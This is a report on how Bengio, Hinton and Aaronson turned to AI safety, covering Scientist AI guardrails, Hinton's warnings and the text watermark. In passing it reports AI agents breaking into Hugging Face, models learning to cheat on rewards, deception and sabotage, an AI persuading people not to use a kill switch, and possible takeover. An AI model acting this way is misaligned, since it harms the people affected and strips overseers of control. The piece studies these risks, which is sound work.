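Bengio knew the arguments about AI risk long before he acted on them. In a 2026 interview, he told Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, that he had first come across them more than a decade earlier. He read Stuart Russell's book on the subject in 2019, and one of his students, David Krueger, was already very worried. Wiblin recalled that in the same year Bengio had told the *New York Times* that such fears were "ridiculous". Bengio thought he had meant the killer robots of the *Terminator* films, but he acknowledged that he had assumed dangerous AI was so far off that people could enjoy the benefits first. He now thinks he was hiding behind that assumption because he wanted to feel good about his work.

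ChatGPT's release in November 2022 made the assumption hard to keep. Bengio knew that neural networks are difficult to control, and in 2023 he had a one-year-old grandchild. He doubts that reason alone would have made him change course, and credits love for his children. For a while he hoped to be reassured, so he talked to people who thought AI would be fine, but they did not convince him. Goldman (2026), in *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he's found a fix*, reports that Bengio felt "desperate" at the time because he had no idea how to fix the problem.

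Bengio gave these accounts about three years after the event, and people tend to make such stories neater in retrospect, though his version is at least unflattering to himself. If it is accurate, it should discourage recruiters, because a commercial product changed what he worked on after years of argument, a book by a respected colleague and a worried student in his own laboratory had failed to. Some of the researchers Gates interviewed also wanted to see the danger in existing systems first. The earlier exposure may still have helped, since Bengio knew where to look once he became worried.

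Many of Bengio's students have not followed him into AI safety. He told Wiblin that they generally agree AI is dangerous but worry about their careers and salaries, and that changing direction is easier for someone already established. A funder who hopes a famous professor will bring along a whole laboratory may get only some of its members.

### What he has produced

Since 2023 Bengio has done some of everything that organisers hope for from an eminent recruit:

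- Open letters: the call for a pause (March 2023) and the one-sentence statement on extinction risk (May 2023).
- Testimony and advice: a United States Senate subcommittee (July 2023), the UN's scientific advisory board, and a speech to the UN Security Council (2026).
- A policy article: "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress", in *Science* (May 2024).
- Reviews of evidence: the International AI Safety Report, as chair (January 2025 and February 2026).
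- Technical papers: *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), a long description of his "Scientist AI" proposal (2025), and *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026).
- An institution: LawZero, a non-profit that is trying to build Scientist AI (June 2025).

The *Science* article had 25 authors, including Hinton and Russell. They argued that safety research was lagging and that governments lacked the institutions to prevent recklessness. They asked companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use.

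The International AI Safety Report grew out of a summit that the British government held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. More than 100 independent experts contributed to the 2026 edition, according to Bengio's website, with nominations from over 30 countries and international organisations. The report reviews the evidence on what AI can do, what risks it brings and which safeguards work, but makes no policy recommendations. It is hard to classify among the outcomes used here because it contains no new theorem or method, but gives officials an account of the evidence that they could not easily produce themselves. Bengio's standing as chair probably made it easier for so many governments to take part.

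His advocacy became blunter in 2026. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, he wrote in *Time* that the incident was a turning point, and in the *Financial Times* that better containment would not solve the problem. He also urged employees who put safety first to leave the leading AI companies, in an article for Transformer. Grosse and Duvenaud did much of their safety research at one of those companies, so Bengio disagrees with much of the field he joined on this question.

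### LawZero

*The Most-Cited Computer Scientist Has a Plan to Make AI More Trustworthy* (Booth, 2025) reported the launch of LawZero on 3 June 2025. LawZero started inside Mila, and many of its researchers have ties to the institute, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*. Its July 2026 paper has 16 authors, and the ten who list LawZero as an affiliation give a rough minimum for its scientific staff. Its donors include the Gates Foundation, Coefficient Giving and Tegmark's Future of Life Institute. It had raised about US$35 million from philanthropy by the time of the 80,000 Hours interview.

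In September 2026 Canada and Germany committed several times as much, up to C$300 million (LawZero, 2026). The money will pay for more researchers, an office in Berlin and a dedicated computing centre in Canada. TVN24's *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec. Pomaga jeden z ojców chrzestnych AI* gives the split as C$150 million from Canada and €100 million, or slightly more, from Germany.

LawZero says it chose to be a non-profit to protect its work from market and government pressure, but its largest backers are now governments. The ministers who announced the money talked about sovereignty and jobs as well as safety. LawZero had appointed a board in January, with Maria Eitel of the Nike Foundation as chair and the historian Yuval Noah Harari among its members. Bengio told Goldman that the board would help decide whom to work with and how to stop the technology from becoming "a tool of domination".

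### How Scientist AI would work

Bengio thinks both stages of a chatbot's training can produce goals that nobody chose. Learning to imitate human text may give a system the human wish to survive, and training it for approval may teach it to flatter or deceive. Scientist AI would use much the same neural networks and raw data, but engineers would label the data differently and change what the training rewards.

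The labels mark direct measurements, proved theorems and the output of executed programs as facts. Nearly everything else is labelled a "communication act", a record that a named source said something at a certain time. A web page's claim that the Earth is flat thus becomes a true record that the page contained the claim. Engineers could choose the label for a whole database at once instead of judging each statement.

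The system then learns to explain these records. To explain why someone made a claim, it must also estimate the probability that the claim is true. For the claim that the Earth is flat, the explanation that best fits all the data is that a group of people share a false belief. Because facts and claims have different forms in the data, a user can later put a question in the factual form and get the system's estimate of what is true instead of an imitation of what a person would say. Bengio told Wiblin that the theorems and program outputs matter mainly because they teach the system the factual form. Their mathematical content is of little use for questions about psychology.

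In mathematical terms, the core of the system is a predictor Q that approximates

P_n(y | x) = P_0(y | x, D_n),

the probability of a statement y given a context x and a dataset D_n of n records. P_0 is the starting point before any data, and it favours short explanations. A second component, the explainer, can propose intermediate statements, such as the steps of a proof, and Q estimates how likely each of them is. Bengio and colleagues call such a predictor honest if it reports its estimates whatever effect they will have. An honest predictor can still be wrong.

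### Why it might have no goals

The argument that the predictor would have no hidden goals depends on never rewarding it in training for what happens after it gives an answer. Bengio compares it to a climate model, which produces the same forecast whether or not the forecast leads people to do something stupid. Earlier designs for question-answering "oracles" lacked this protection. An AI rewarded for the accuracy of its future predictions has an incentive to make the world easier to predict, for example by eliminating people.

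Some predictions influence their own outcome. If voters trusted an AI enough, it could predict that either candidate would win an election and be right. The predictor would therefore estimate what would happen if the system published a given answer. Separate code that people can inspect would choose between answers that are equally self-fulfilling.

Bengio and colleagues use symmetries to define the rule about training more exactly. For example, a number might move up or down one step at a time, with odds that depend on a published forecast. Before any forecast, up and down are mirror images. A predictor that respects this symmetry can pull the number towards +5 only if it pulls just as hard towards −5, so it cannot steer the number to +5 from every starting point. But it could steer the number to zero, because zero is its own mirror image. They acknowledge this gap and say the protection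 depends on how many such symmetries there are. Outcomes that people care about, such as whether a company keeps control of its servers, are rarely so symmetrical.

### The guardrail

The first planned use is as a guardrail that checks answers, or the actions of another company's AI agent, before they take effect. For a harmful event H with probability p, the log-odds are ln(p / (1 − p)). The guardrail blocks an answer if letting it through, rather than withholding it, would raise the log-odds of H by at least a threshold α. If α is 1, the guardrail blocks an answer that raises the probability of H from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, which increases the log-odds by about 2.3. It allows an answer that raises the probability from 1 in 10,000 to 1.1 in 10,000, which increases the log-odds by about 0.1.

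The harder problem is what to do when the guardrail is unsure how the world works. Suppose it has two theories. One has a weight of 0.9 and puts the probability of harm from an action at 0.001, while the other has a weight of 0.1 and puts it at 0.3. The average is

0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.0309,

or about 3%. If society tolerates a 5% risk, a guardrail that uses the average lets the action through, although the true risk is 30% if the second theory is right. A cautious rule uses the highest estimate from any theory that is still plausible, here 0.3, and blocks the action.

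*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* contains a result on how small a theory's weight can be while the theory still counts as plausible. Let w be the true theory's starting weight and δ the chance of failure that designers will accept. If they keep every theory whose weight is above a cutoff smaller than δ × w, then with probability at least 1 − δ they will never discard the true theory, however much data arrives. If δ is 5% and w is 0.5, the cutoff must be below 0.025, so designers keep the theory with weight 0.1.

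The same paper gives a weaker bound that needs no cutoff. This bound is the largest product of any theory's weight and its estimate of harm, divided by δ × w. Here it equals 0.03 / 0.025 = 1.2, which is useless because no probability exceeds 1.

The cautious rule could block nearly every action. Nobody knows the starting weight of the true theory, and if a million theories begin with equal weight, the cutoff has to be below 1 in 20 million. Almost any action will look dangerous under some theory that unlikely. The guardrail in the July 2026 paper instead uses the averaged estimate and relies on a threshold low enough to allow for error. The average still gives some protection. In the example, a theory with only a tenth of the weight makes the estimate about 31 times higher than the leading theory alone would.

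### What the July 2026 paper proves

Training with the right aim might still produce a dangerous predictor by accident, and Bengio and colleagues tried to put an upper limit on the chance of this. Designers name a harmful event, such as the system copying itself to an outside server. A predictor counts as dangerous if deploying it behind its guardrail would raise the log-odds of that event by more than a set amount, compared with deploying a system that never answers.

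Now sort all possible predictors into bands with similar training error. Let R be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the network's settings are random, and let C be the largest factor by which training can increase the share within a band. The theorem states that at every step of training

Pr(dangerous) ≤ C × R.

If one predictor in a billion is dangerous and training can raise that share at most a thousandfold, the chance of ending up with a dangerous one is at most one in a million. The proof is short. If no band can contain more than a share C × R of dangerous predictors, neither can all the bands together. Whether this limit is reassuring therefore depends on whether C and R are small.

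The argument for a small R is that serious harm requires many coordinated errors. Bengio and colleagues imagine a mental-health chatbot whose guardrail would have to misjudge 100 critical messages for each of 100 users for such harm to occur. If 1% of predictors make any given error and the errors are independent, the share that make all 10,000 is 10^−20,000. They offer this only as an illustration, and the theorem does not assume independence. But the number is so small because the errors are treated as independent, and a neural network's errors are often related. A single mistaken belief, such as that flattering a lonely person is harmless, could produce most of the 10,000 errors.

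The argument for a small C is that training gives no direct reward for causing harm, so it does not favour the dangerous predictors. But it could still produce one indirectly. Researchers have long worried that a network trained only for accuracy could develop internal goals and predict well in order to achieve them. Bengio and colleagues reply that such a network would either reveal its plans in the explanations it has to give or make a coordinated pattern of errors that training penalises. They concede that the network might hold beliefs it cannot put into words, which this reply does not fully cover.

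Neither C nor R can be calculated in practice. Testers could refute the claim that R is small by finding many dangerous predictors in one band, but finding none would not confirm it.

The theorem also has several limits. It measures danger by the best estimate available from the data, so it offers no protection against hazards the data does not reveal. It assumes that nobody has rigged the data, and that a perfect predictor's guardrail would be good enough over a whole deployment, although many small permitted risks could add up. It does not cover deliberate misuse, honest mistakes, interactions between several predictors, or agents built on top of the predictor. The paper sets out what data labelling must achieve but gives no finished method for it. LawZero's public summary, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), acknowledges most of these limits.

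The paper is technical work in the sense used here, since anyone can check the theorem and challenge its assumptions. For now, the paper is mainly useful because it states precisely what would have to be true for Scientist AI to be safe.

### Experiments

The research that LawZero lists includes no trained Scientist AI of any size. The one experiment listed tested whether existing language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters can detect when someone disturbs their internal activations. The models detected the disturbances easily, often with perfect accuracy. This matters for safety because a model might use such signals to detect that it is in training, but the experiment did not test whether Bengio's design works.

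Bengio described two planned tests to Wiblin. In the first, LawZero would train models with fewer than 10 billion parameters from scratch and compare each with an ordinary model of the same size trained on the same data. In the second, it would continue training a large existing model with the new method and measure whether deception falls and ability holds up during that training. The second test would be cheaper and closer to a usable product, but the theorem would not apply to the resulting model. Measuring ability has already proved difficult. LawZero found that most open models do worse on standard benchmarks after a little extra training of any kind, probably because their developers had tuned them to those benchmarks.

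### Objections and replies

Bengio's optimism goes well beyond this evidence. In January 2026 he told Goldman that his hopes had risen "by a big margin" in a year, though he admitted that few people who work on catastrophic risk felt the same. Later that year he told Wiblin that about eight months of mathematical work had made him more hopeful. He had become confident enough to think that a dictatorship built on AI was now a more likely disaster than accidental loss of control. He also said that everyone, including him, tends to think well of their own work, a bias he says kept him from taking the risk seriously before 2023.

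Wiblin asked Bengio whether goals would return as soon as anyone used the predictor. A user could ask it which action is most likely to achieve an aim and then take that action, which would turn the predictor into an agent. Bengio agreed, and plans to build an agent in roughly this way. He accepted that an agent trained separately could learn to exploit the guardrail's mistakes. He proposes to use one network as both agent and guardrail, and to avoid pushing the agent's training into areas where the guardrail is unsure. He said the same mathematics would protect such an agent, but the July paper does not contain a proof of this.

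A second doubt was whether a system that only predicts could compete with agents that learn by acting. Bengio replied that it could learn from records of what any agent did and what followed, and could work out which experiments would teach it most. He expects it to be more capable than current models because it would look for causes, which tend to stay the same when circumstances change. Wiblin asked why, in that case, companies were not already pursuing the idea. Bengio said that they were absorbed in small improvements to their current methods and that he had not yet published the mathematics. The mathematics came out in July, so the second reason no longer applies. Running Scientist AI as a separate guardrail, as capable as the model it checks, would also roughly double a company's computing costs, though Bengio thinks a more specialised guardrail could be smaller.

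It is also unclear how well the predictor would do outside mathematics and science, because it would have few verified facts there. Bengio answered that it would become less confident in those areas, and that a guardrail should refuse when it is uncertain. Refusing is reasonable when an action might be catastrophic, but companies could easily switch off a guardrail that often refused in everyday decisions about people.

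Time may be the most serious constraint. Wiblin argued that patching the worst faults in current systems might cut the risk of disaster from 50% to 10%, which would be worth more than a perfect method that removed the remaining 10%. Bengio wants people to do both, since his programme would cost a small fraction of what companies spend and he regards even a 1% chance of catastrophe as unacceptable. He plans to release a rough guardrail early, without the full guarantees, and use the time this gains to develop the rest. He expects the agent to take years. A full-scale model trained from scratch would cost billions, far more than Canada and Germany have promised.

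## Case history: Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google and his public warnings

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio, changed his mind about AI in the same few months as Bengio but did not start a new research programme. In the spring of 2023 he was 75, a professor emeritus at the University of Toronto and a vice president of Google, where he had worked half time since it bought his company in 2013. On 1 May the *New York Times* announced his departure in an interview, *‘The godfather of AI’ leaves Google and warns of danger ahead*, in which Metz (2023) wrote that Hinton was joining the critics who say the big AI companies are racing towards danger.

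Hinton objected the same day in a tweet quoted by the Boston television station WHDH, saying he had left so that he could talk about the dangers "without considering how this impacts Google" and that Google had acted very responsibly. He later gave more mundane reasons. In a June 2024 interview for the University of Edinburgh, he said he left "because I was old" and used the opportunity to warn people. He told Zhao (2025), in *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*, that he had always planned to retire at 75 and had timed his exit to suit the interview.

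The popular story that Hinton resigned on principle is therefore only partly true. He gave up little by leaving, so his case is a poor guide to what a 50-year-old researcher who runs a laboratory would do. Toronto Life's *Rage Against the Machine* (2023) also reports that his Toronto colleague Roger Grosse had urged him to speak up.

### Why digital networks worried him

Hinton had been trying to make AI use less energy by building a network that worked more like a brain. A human brain runs on about 12 watts, while ChatGPT used roughly a gigawatt-hour a day by one estimate. His network used less power but performed worse, and it could pass on what it had learned only slowly, as a teacher does. This made him ask what conventional networks were doing better.

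His answer was that digital copies can share what they learn. A network stores its knowledge as a long list of connection strengths, w. A company can run N identical copies and give each one different material to read. Each copy i works out the adjustment gᵢ that would reduce its own errors, and every copy then applies the average:

w_new = w_old − η × (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_N) / N,

where η sets the size of the step. If 1,000 copies each read a different book, all of them learn something from 1,000 books in the time it takes to read one. People cannot do this, because no two brains have the same wiring and one person's connection strengths would be useless in another's head. They have to put what they know into sentences.

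In the University of Toronto's *What happens when AI is smarter than us?* (2026), Hinton put the advantage of digital copies over people in sharing information at "billions of times". Rough arithmetic gives a similar figure. If a sentence carries about 100 bits and copies of a network with a trillion connections share one bit per connection, one exchange between copies carries ten billion times as much as the sentence. But this compares only how much each channel can carry, and much of what the copies exchange may be redundant.

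Hinton had assumed for about 50 years that the brain was the better learning machine. After deciding that he was wrong, he expected AI to become smarter than people in five to 20 years. The argument supports the view that AI could come to know far more than any person, but not that it would want power. Hinton bases that second claim on the reasoning Gates put to interviewees, that a system with almost any goal will do better if it stays switched on and gains more control.

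Nick Frosst, the first person Hinton hired at Google's Toronto laboratory and later a co-founder of the AI company Cohere, rejected this second step. He told Toronto Life that language models only predict the next word and "don't have the potential to go rogue". Hinton replied that predicting the next word well requires understanding the question, but he didn't address what the models would do. The attack on Hugging Face has since made Frosst's position much harder to defend, because the agents that broke in were built on language models.

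### Why he became an advocate

Hinton seems never to have planned to do alignment research. Two days after the *Times* interview, he told a conference that he wished he had "a nice, simple solution" to push but did not (Brown, *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*). In 2025 he told Zhao that he had stopped taking students and that his mission was "not doing further research", because he was a bit old for that.

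Hinton is modest about what any one researcher can add. He told Zhao that AI might have arrived a week or two later without him. When he was developing his ideas, perhaps a hundred people in the world worked on them, so each had a reasonable chance of finding something important. Hundreds of thousands now compete for the next big idea in AI. Far fewer people work on alignment, which fits his advice that very good young researchers should go into it.

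Hinton could offer AI safety his reputation. A former Google colleague had warned him that the subject might overshadow his science, but he told Toronto Life, "The best thing you can do with a good reputation is squander it." By late 2023 he had received more than a thousand interview requests. He had spoken with American senators and the White House, dined with Canada's prime minister, Justin Trudeau, for two and a half hours, and advised a dozen of the British prime minister's staff to consider a universal basic income. He declined to appear before a House of Representatives committee chaired by the Republican Jim Jordan because he thought the Republicans wanted fake news. Much of his contact with politicians has been private, which makes its influence hard to trace.

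Hinton gained a larger platform when he shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics with John Hopfield for work on neural networks. In *First reactions* (2024), a telephone interview just after he heard the news, he said he hoped the award would make people take his fears more seriously. At a press conference that day, he called for many of the best young researchers to work on safety and for governments to make large companies provide the computing they need, according to the University of Toronto's *In his words* (2024). At the Nobel banquet, he warned that companies chasing short-term profits would not put safety first (*Banquet speech*). He decided to spend the prize money on an award for young researchers at a leading machine-learning conference.

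Hinton's best-known demand is that the leading AI companies spend a third of their research and development money on safety and ethical use. He and 23 other experts made it in October 2023, and he, Bengio and others repeated it in *Science* in 2024. In January 2026 Hinton estimated that 99% of corporate investment went to making models smarter and 1% to safety. If he is right, he was asking for roughly a thirtyfold increase. Also in January 2026, the University of Toronto announced a gift of US$700,000 from the Good Ventures foundation to support his advocacy. As with Russell, the funding came after he had already turned to AI safety.

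### The briefing in Congress

On 16 September 2026 Hinton spoke to members of Congress at a closed briefing organised by Senator Bernie Sanders. *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026) lists the other experts as Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the Hugging Face attack. When reporters asked afterwards how long lawmakers had to act, Hinton replied, "Maybe a year, but not much more than a year" (NDTV Profit, *'Godfather of AI' Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act*, 2026). He called the Hugging Face attack a "little Chernobyl" and said that AI development had to slow down. In 2023 he had told the *Spectator* journalist Lazarus that there was no chance whatsoever of a pause, because China would not stop.

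Sanders had invited both parties, but almost everyone who came was a Democrat. The one Republican was John Kennedy of Louisiana, according to the South Korean broadcaster SBS's *'AI 대부' 힌턴 "안전장치 안 만들면 아마 1년 내 통제력 상실* (2026). Kennedy thought even a 1% chance of AI endangering humanity deserved serious attention, but he also thought Congress was not ready to seek a global solution.

Kennedy and, separately, two House members had proposed "kill switch" laws meant to keep advanced AI under human control. Hinton had already dismissed kill switches in his conversation with Zhao, so even a sympathetic audience in Congress was considering a remedy he does not believe in. He expects a system much smarter than people to persuade whoever holds the switch not to use it, for example by warning that the electricity would fail and people would starve.

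### Maternal instincts

In August 2025, Hinton offered his own proposal for making AI safe, telling an industry conference that developers should give AI something like maternal instincts. The only case he knows of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one is a baby controlling its mother. Evolution made the baby's crying hard for her to bear and made caring for the baby rewarding. If developers could build a machine that cared more about people than about itself, it could rewrite its own code but would not want to, because the change would harm the people it cared about. Other AI "mothers" would restrain one that went wrong.

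The argument about rewriting code can be put more exactly. Let U measure how well people fare, and suppose U is all the machine cares about. It will replace U with a new goal V only if

E[U | adopt V] > E[U | keep U],

that is, if it expects people to be better off after the change. A machine that pursued V would usually do less for people, so it would refuse. However, the same reasoning holds whatever U stands for. A machine with a slightly wrong idea of human welfare would defend that idea just as firmly, and developers would have to get U right before the machine became too capable to correct. Russell's design tries to avoid this problem by keeping the machine unsure of its goal.

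The analogy also uses a weak sense of control. A baby can get itself fed but does not decide where the family lives. Hinton accepts this and says that people would be the babies, though many who work on AI safety would count permanent dependence as a failure.

Hinton has not specified a training method, a measure of care or an experiment for the proposal, so it is not technical work in the sense used here. He told Zhao that he had held the view for only a few months and had not read all the literature. He also objected that aligning AI with human values is impossible because people's values conflict. Such conflict is a real political problem, but aligning AI with the intentions of developers or users does not require everyone to agree. His suggestion that companies should stop training models on material such as the diaries of serial killers is more modest and much easier to test.

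When someone asked Hinton in November 2025 whether work on the maternal idea had begun, he answered "Not really". A year later Balogh (2026), in *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, built a toy version in which the machine is first a child that has to learn care from a mother network. In this small simulated world people get thirsty, and the machine must bring them water within two steps or do its own task for a reward. The water may be poisoned. Each action a in a situation s gets a score

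g(s, a) = 1 − C(s, a),

where C is the least harm the machine can be sure of not exceeding if it takes that action and then chooses well. The machine may take only actions that score at least ½, or the best available if none does. Among those it follows its own reward.

Suppose the water is poisoned and two steps remain. If the machine does its own task now, it hurts nobody yet, but it must then give the poison or miss the deadline, so the task scores 0.2. Replacing the water scores 1 and is the only action allowed. The veto's strictness matters because if the designer only multiplied the value of a harmful action by 0.2, the machine would choose harm whenever the reward was more than five times that of the safe action. In the tests, machines with the veto caused no avoidable harm in 486 episodes.

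Balogh takes this as support for Hinton's claim that care and capability are separable. But he has no general result on whether the machine would choose to keep its care mechanism, and the maternal idea depends most on its doing so. He also fixed the definition of harm by hand and protected the veto from the machine's own reward, so his design resembles Bengio's guardrail more than a machine that wants to care as a mother does.

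### The Hinton Lectures

Hinton has also used his name to draw an audience for AI safety researchers. In 2024, he and the Global Risk Institute, which serves the financial industry, founded an annual public lecture series in Toronto in partnership with the AI Safety Foundation. According to the AI Safety Foundation's *The Hinton Lectures™ Return* (2025), five safety experts, including Hinton, chose the alignment researcher Owain Evans as the 2025 speaker. Evans described how advanced AI systems can deceive people and sabotage their work.

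Paul Christiano, one of the four people at MIRI's first workshop and a board member of the OpenAI Foundation since September, gave the lectures on 9–11 November 2026. In the first, he argued that there is a high risk of AI systems taking control from people within three years. Training rewards models for high scores, so they learn to cheat, and penalising the cheating sometimes teaches them to cheat more cleverly. He thought the odds of a takeover would be about even if companies built AI as fast and easily as they could. He hoped for much better, and stressed that any number was a subjective opinion. In September he had put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026).

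Rob Wiblin, who introduced a repost of the lectures, had been frustrated that Christiano published so little in recent years. The series gave Christiano three evenings to speak and press coverage in several languages. It is hard to say how much of that attention was due to Hinton. Infobae's headline identified Christiano by his position at OpenAI, which would have made news anyway. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Le « parrain » de l'intelligence artificielle met en garde contre un risque* (2026) put Hinton, the "godfather" of AI, in its headline, although the forecast it reported was Christiano's.

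According to *That's Terrifying* (2026), from the partisan site Freedom Bunker, Hinton was scheduled to address the European Union's 27 leaders in Dublin that Friday and said he would tell government leaders about Christiano's timeline.

### His record as a forecaster

Hinton's most famous forecast was wrong. In 2016 he said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Ten years later, hospitals still train and employ radiologists. AI became good at reading many kinds of scan, but radiologists do much more than read scans, and hospitals change slowly.

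With language he erred in the opposite direction. He told Zhao that around 2015 he would have put a system able to answer any question like "a not very good expert" 30 years away, and it took less than ten. His later statements concern different events, so they do not form a single series:

| Date | Statement | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | AI smarter than people in five to 20 years | Toronto Life |
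| December 2024 | 10–20% chance that AI causes human extinction within 30 years | La Nouvelle Tribune |
| January 2026 | AI smarter than people, probably in the next few decades | University of Toronto |
| September 2026 | Congress has "maybe a year" to act | NDTV Profit |
| November 2026 | Had been telling people "within 10 years"; now hears 18 months from Christiano | Freedom Bunker |

Jensen Huang, the longtime head of the chipmaker Nvidia, complained in September that a 10% figure from Hinton was "not grounded on science". Nvidia's sales depend on demand for AI, but Huang is right that the figure doesn't come from a model. Hinton largely agrees. He told Zhao that everyone is guessing, and compared forecasting to driving in fog. Fog that removes 99% of the light over 100 yards removes 99.99% over 200, so a driver who sees clearly at one distance sees nothing at twice that distance. He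 thought people could see one or two years ahead in AI, but that ten years was much too far. By that standard, his 30-year estimate of extinction deserves very little weight, as would a confident estimate that the risk is negligible.

Hinton learned early that eminence in one subject is a poor guide to another. His doctoral supervisor at Edinburgh, Christopher Longuet-Higgins, became a professor of chemistry at Cambridge in his early thirties and switched to neural networks at about 40. Longuet-Higgins then decided they were the wrong approach and kept trying to talk Hinton out of them. Hinton's expertise is in how networks learn, so his opinion should count for more on what AI will be able to do than on how hospitals will use it or whether a machine will seek power. Even on capabilities, his shortest timeline now comes from Christiano, so their forecasts are not independent if both men give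 a minister the same warning.

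## Case histories: cryptographers and complexity theorists

Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist and professor at the University of Texas at Austin, had studied the limits of quantum computers for about two decades when OpenAI approached him in the spring of 2022. His field includes complexity theory, which studies how hard problems are for computers to solve, and cryptography, which studies how to keep information secret. Aaronson says in *Openness on OpenAI* that Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike recruited him. He told the podcast host Daniel Filan that he was very sceptical at first and wondered why they wanted a quantum computing theorist.

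Aaronson had known Eliezer Yudkowsky's circle since about 2006 but kept his distance. Although he accepted that machines could become much more intelligent than people, he objected that scientists need either experiments or a clear mathematical theory to find out when they are wrong, and alignment had neither. GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E made experiments possible. Like Bengio, he moved into AI safety only when there were working systems to study. By May 2024 he thought that avoiding the subject for 15 years had been a huge mistake.

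OpenAI asked Aaronson to join for a year, but he stayed for two, working mostly from Austin. He looked for projects that the company could use in its products, that addressed a real worry, and that theoretical computer science could help with. In *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*, he admitted that he had feared nothing would meet all three conditions.

### How the watermark works

Aaronson's main project did meet them. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives each candidate token i a probability p_i, and the company's software then picks one at random using these probabilities. Before ChatGPT's release, Aaronson had the idea of leaving the probabilities unchanged and replacing the randomness.

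The replacement is a pseudorandom function, a formula that uses a secret key to turn any input into a number that looks random to anyone without the key. For each candidate, the software feeds in that token and the few before it and gets a number r_i between 0 and 1. It then picks the token with the largest value of

r_i^(1/p_i).

Suppose the model has written "The soup was" and considers three words:

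| Word | Probability p | Keyed number r | r^(1/p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| hot | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| cold | 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| salty | 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.33 |

The software writes "hot", although "hot" has the lowest r. An unlikely word needs an r very close to 1 to win.

Over many sentences, the rule picks each word exactly as often as ordinary sampling from the model's probabilities would. The winning word is the one with the smallest value of −ln(r_i)/p_i. If r_i is random, this value behaves like the waiting time for an event that happens at an average rate of p_i. The probability that event i happens first is its share of the total rate, which is p_i because the probabilities add up to 1. A reader without the key therefore cannot tell watermarked text from ordinary output, and the text is no worse. Aaronson found that this surprised people more than anything else about the scheme.

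The detector needs the text and the key but not the user's prompt or the model's probabilities. It recalculates r for each token and adds up −ln(1 − r). In ordinary text r is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so each token scores 1 on average, with a standard deviation of 1. In watermarked text the chosen tokens tend to have a high r. If the model always chooses between two equally likely tokens, the chosen token's r is the larger of two random numbers and the average score rises to 1.5.

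Over 100 tokens, watermarked text then scores about 150 and ordinary text about 100, with a standard deviation of 10. A detector that flags everything above 135 would wrongly accuse fewer than one ordinary passage in 1,000 and would miss about 9% of the watermarked ones. More choice at each step makes detection easier:

| Equally likely tokens at each step | Average score per token | Tokens needed for a gap of five standard deviations |
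|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | no number is enough |
| 2 | 1.5 | 100 |
| 3 | 1.83 | 36 |
| 4 | 2.08 | 22 |

A token that is certain to come next carries no signal, because the software must pick it whatever its r. If someone asks for the first 200 prime numbers, there is almost nowhere to hide a watermark. If half the tokens in a text are certain and the rest are coin-flips, the gap per token halves and the detector needs 400 tokens instead of 100. Aaronson proved a general version of this, in which the number of tokens needed grows in proportion to

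(1/δ²) × ln(1/α),

where δ is the average entropy per token (a measure of how unpredictable the text is to the model) and α is the acceptable chance of error. Hendrik Kirchner, an engineer at OpenAI, built a prototype that gave a reasonable signal after a few hundred tokens.

The scheme tolerates light editing. In early 2023 each number r depended on a run of five tokens, so changing one word spoiled at most five scores. Longer runs would make the watermark harder to notice but easier to damage. A student can defeat the scheme by asking for an essay in French and putting it through a translation program, or by having another model paraphrase it.

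Keeping the key secret also has a drawback, since outsiders must rely on the company to run the detector. If the company published the key, anyone could check a text, but a cheat could edit until the detector found nothing, and a forger could put the company's watermark on something its model never wrote. Another drawback is that the same prompt produces the same answer every time unless the software mixes in true randomness. *TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues, 2026) uses two keys to restore the variety.

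### Four years to deployment

In May 2024, as the Superalignment team was breaking up, Aaronson planned to spend his last months at OpenAI trying to get the watermark released. In his October 2025 talk *Theory and AI Alignment*, he reported that OpenAI had never deployed it, partly because it feared that customers would dislike the idea and switch to a competitor.

Google was less worried. The Decoder's *Google DeepMind open-sources AI text watermarking for Gemini* describes the text version of SynthID, Google's family of watermarks, which Aaronson considers extremely similar to his own. The software draws several candidate words from the model's probabilities and puts them through a knockout tournament, with a secret key and the preceding words deciding each round (The Next Web, 2026). Google found no measurable difference in quality across roughly 20 million Gemini responses. But when Aaronson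 gave his talk, people had to apply to use the detector and Google rarely granted access, so it was little help to the colleagues who kept begging him for a way to catch cheating students.

European law gave the other companies a new reason to watermark text. The EU's AI Act requires providers to make generated text identifiable by machine, and they had until 2 December 2026 to make older models comply, according to Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026). In August Anthropic began watermarking Claude's text. It describes its method as a version of SynthID's and traces this family of methods to Aaronson's 2022 proposal. In *Anthropic’s LLM watermarking*, Aaronson expressed surprise that watermarking was happening at all and thanked the EU.

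OpenAI has also adopted SynthID, but not for text. *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) announced it for images in May and extended it to audio at the end of July. On 5 October, OpenAI announced a different watermark for text in *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026). Digital Trends' *OpenAI is adding invisible watermarks to ChatGPT and Codex* calls this system textGrain. textGrain also hides a statistical signal in the choice of words, but that alone does not make it Aaronson's scheme. OpenAI is introducing it for users in the EU, and customers elsewhere who build on its models can opt in. Only approved researchers and expert organisations can apply to use the detector.

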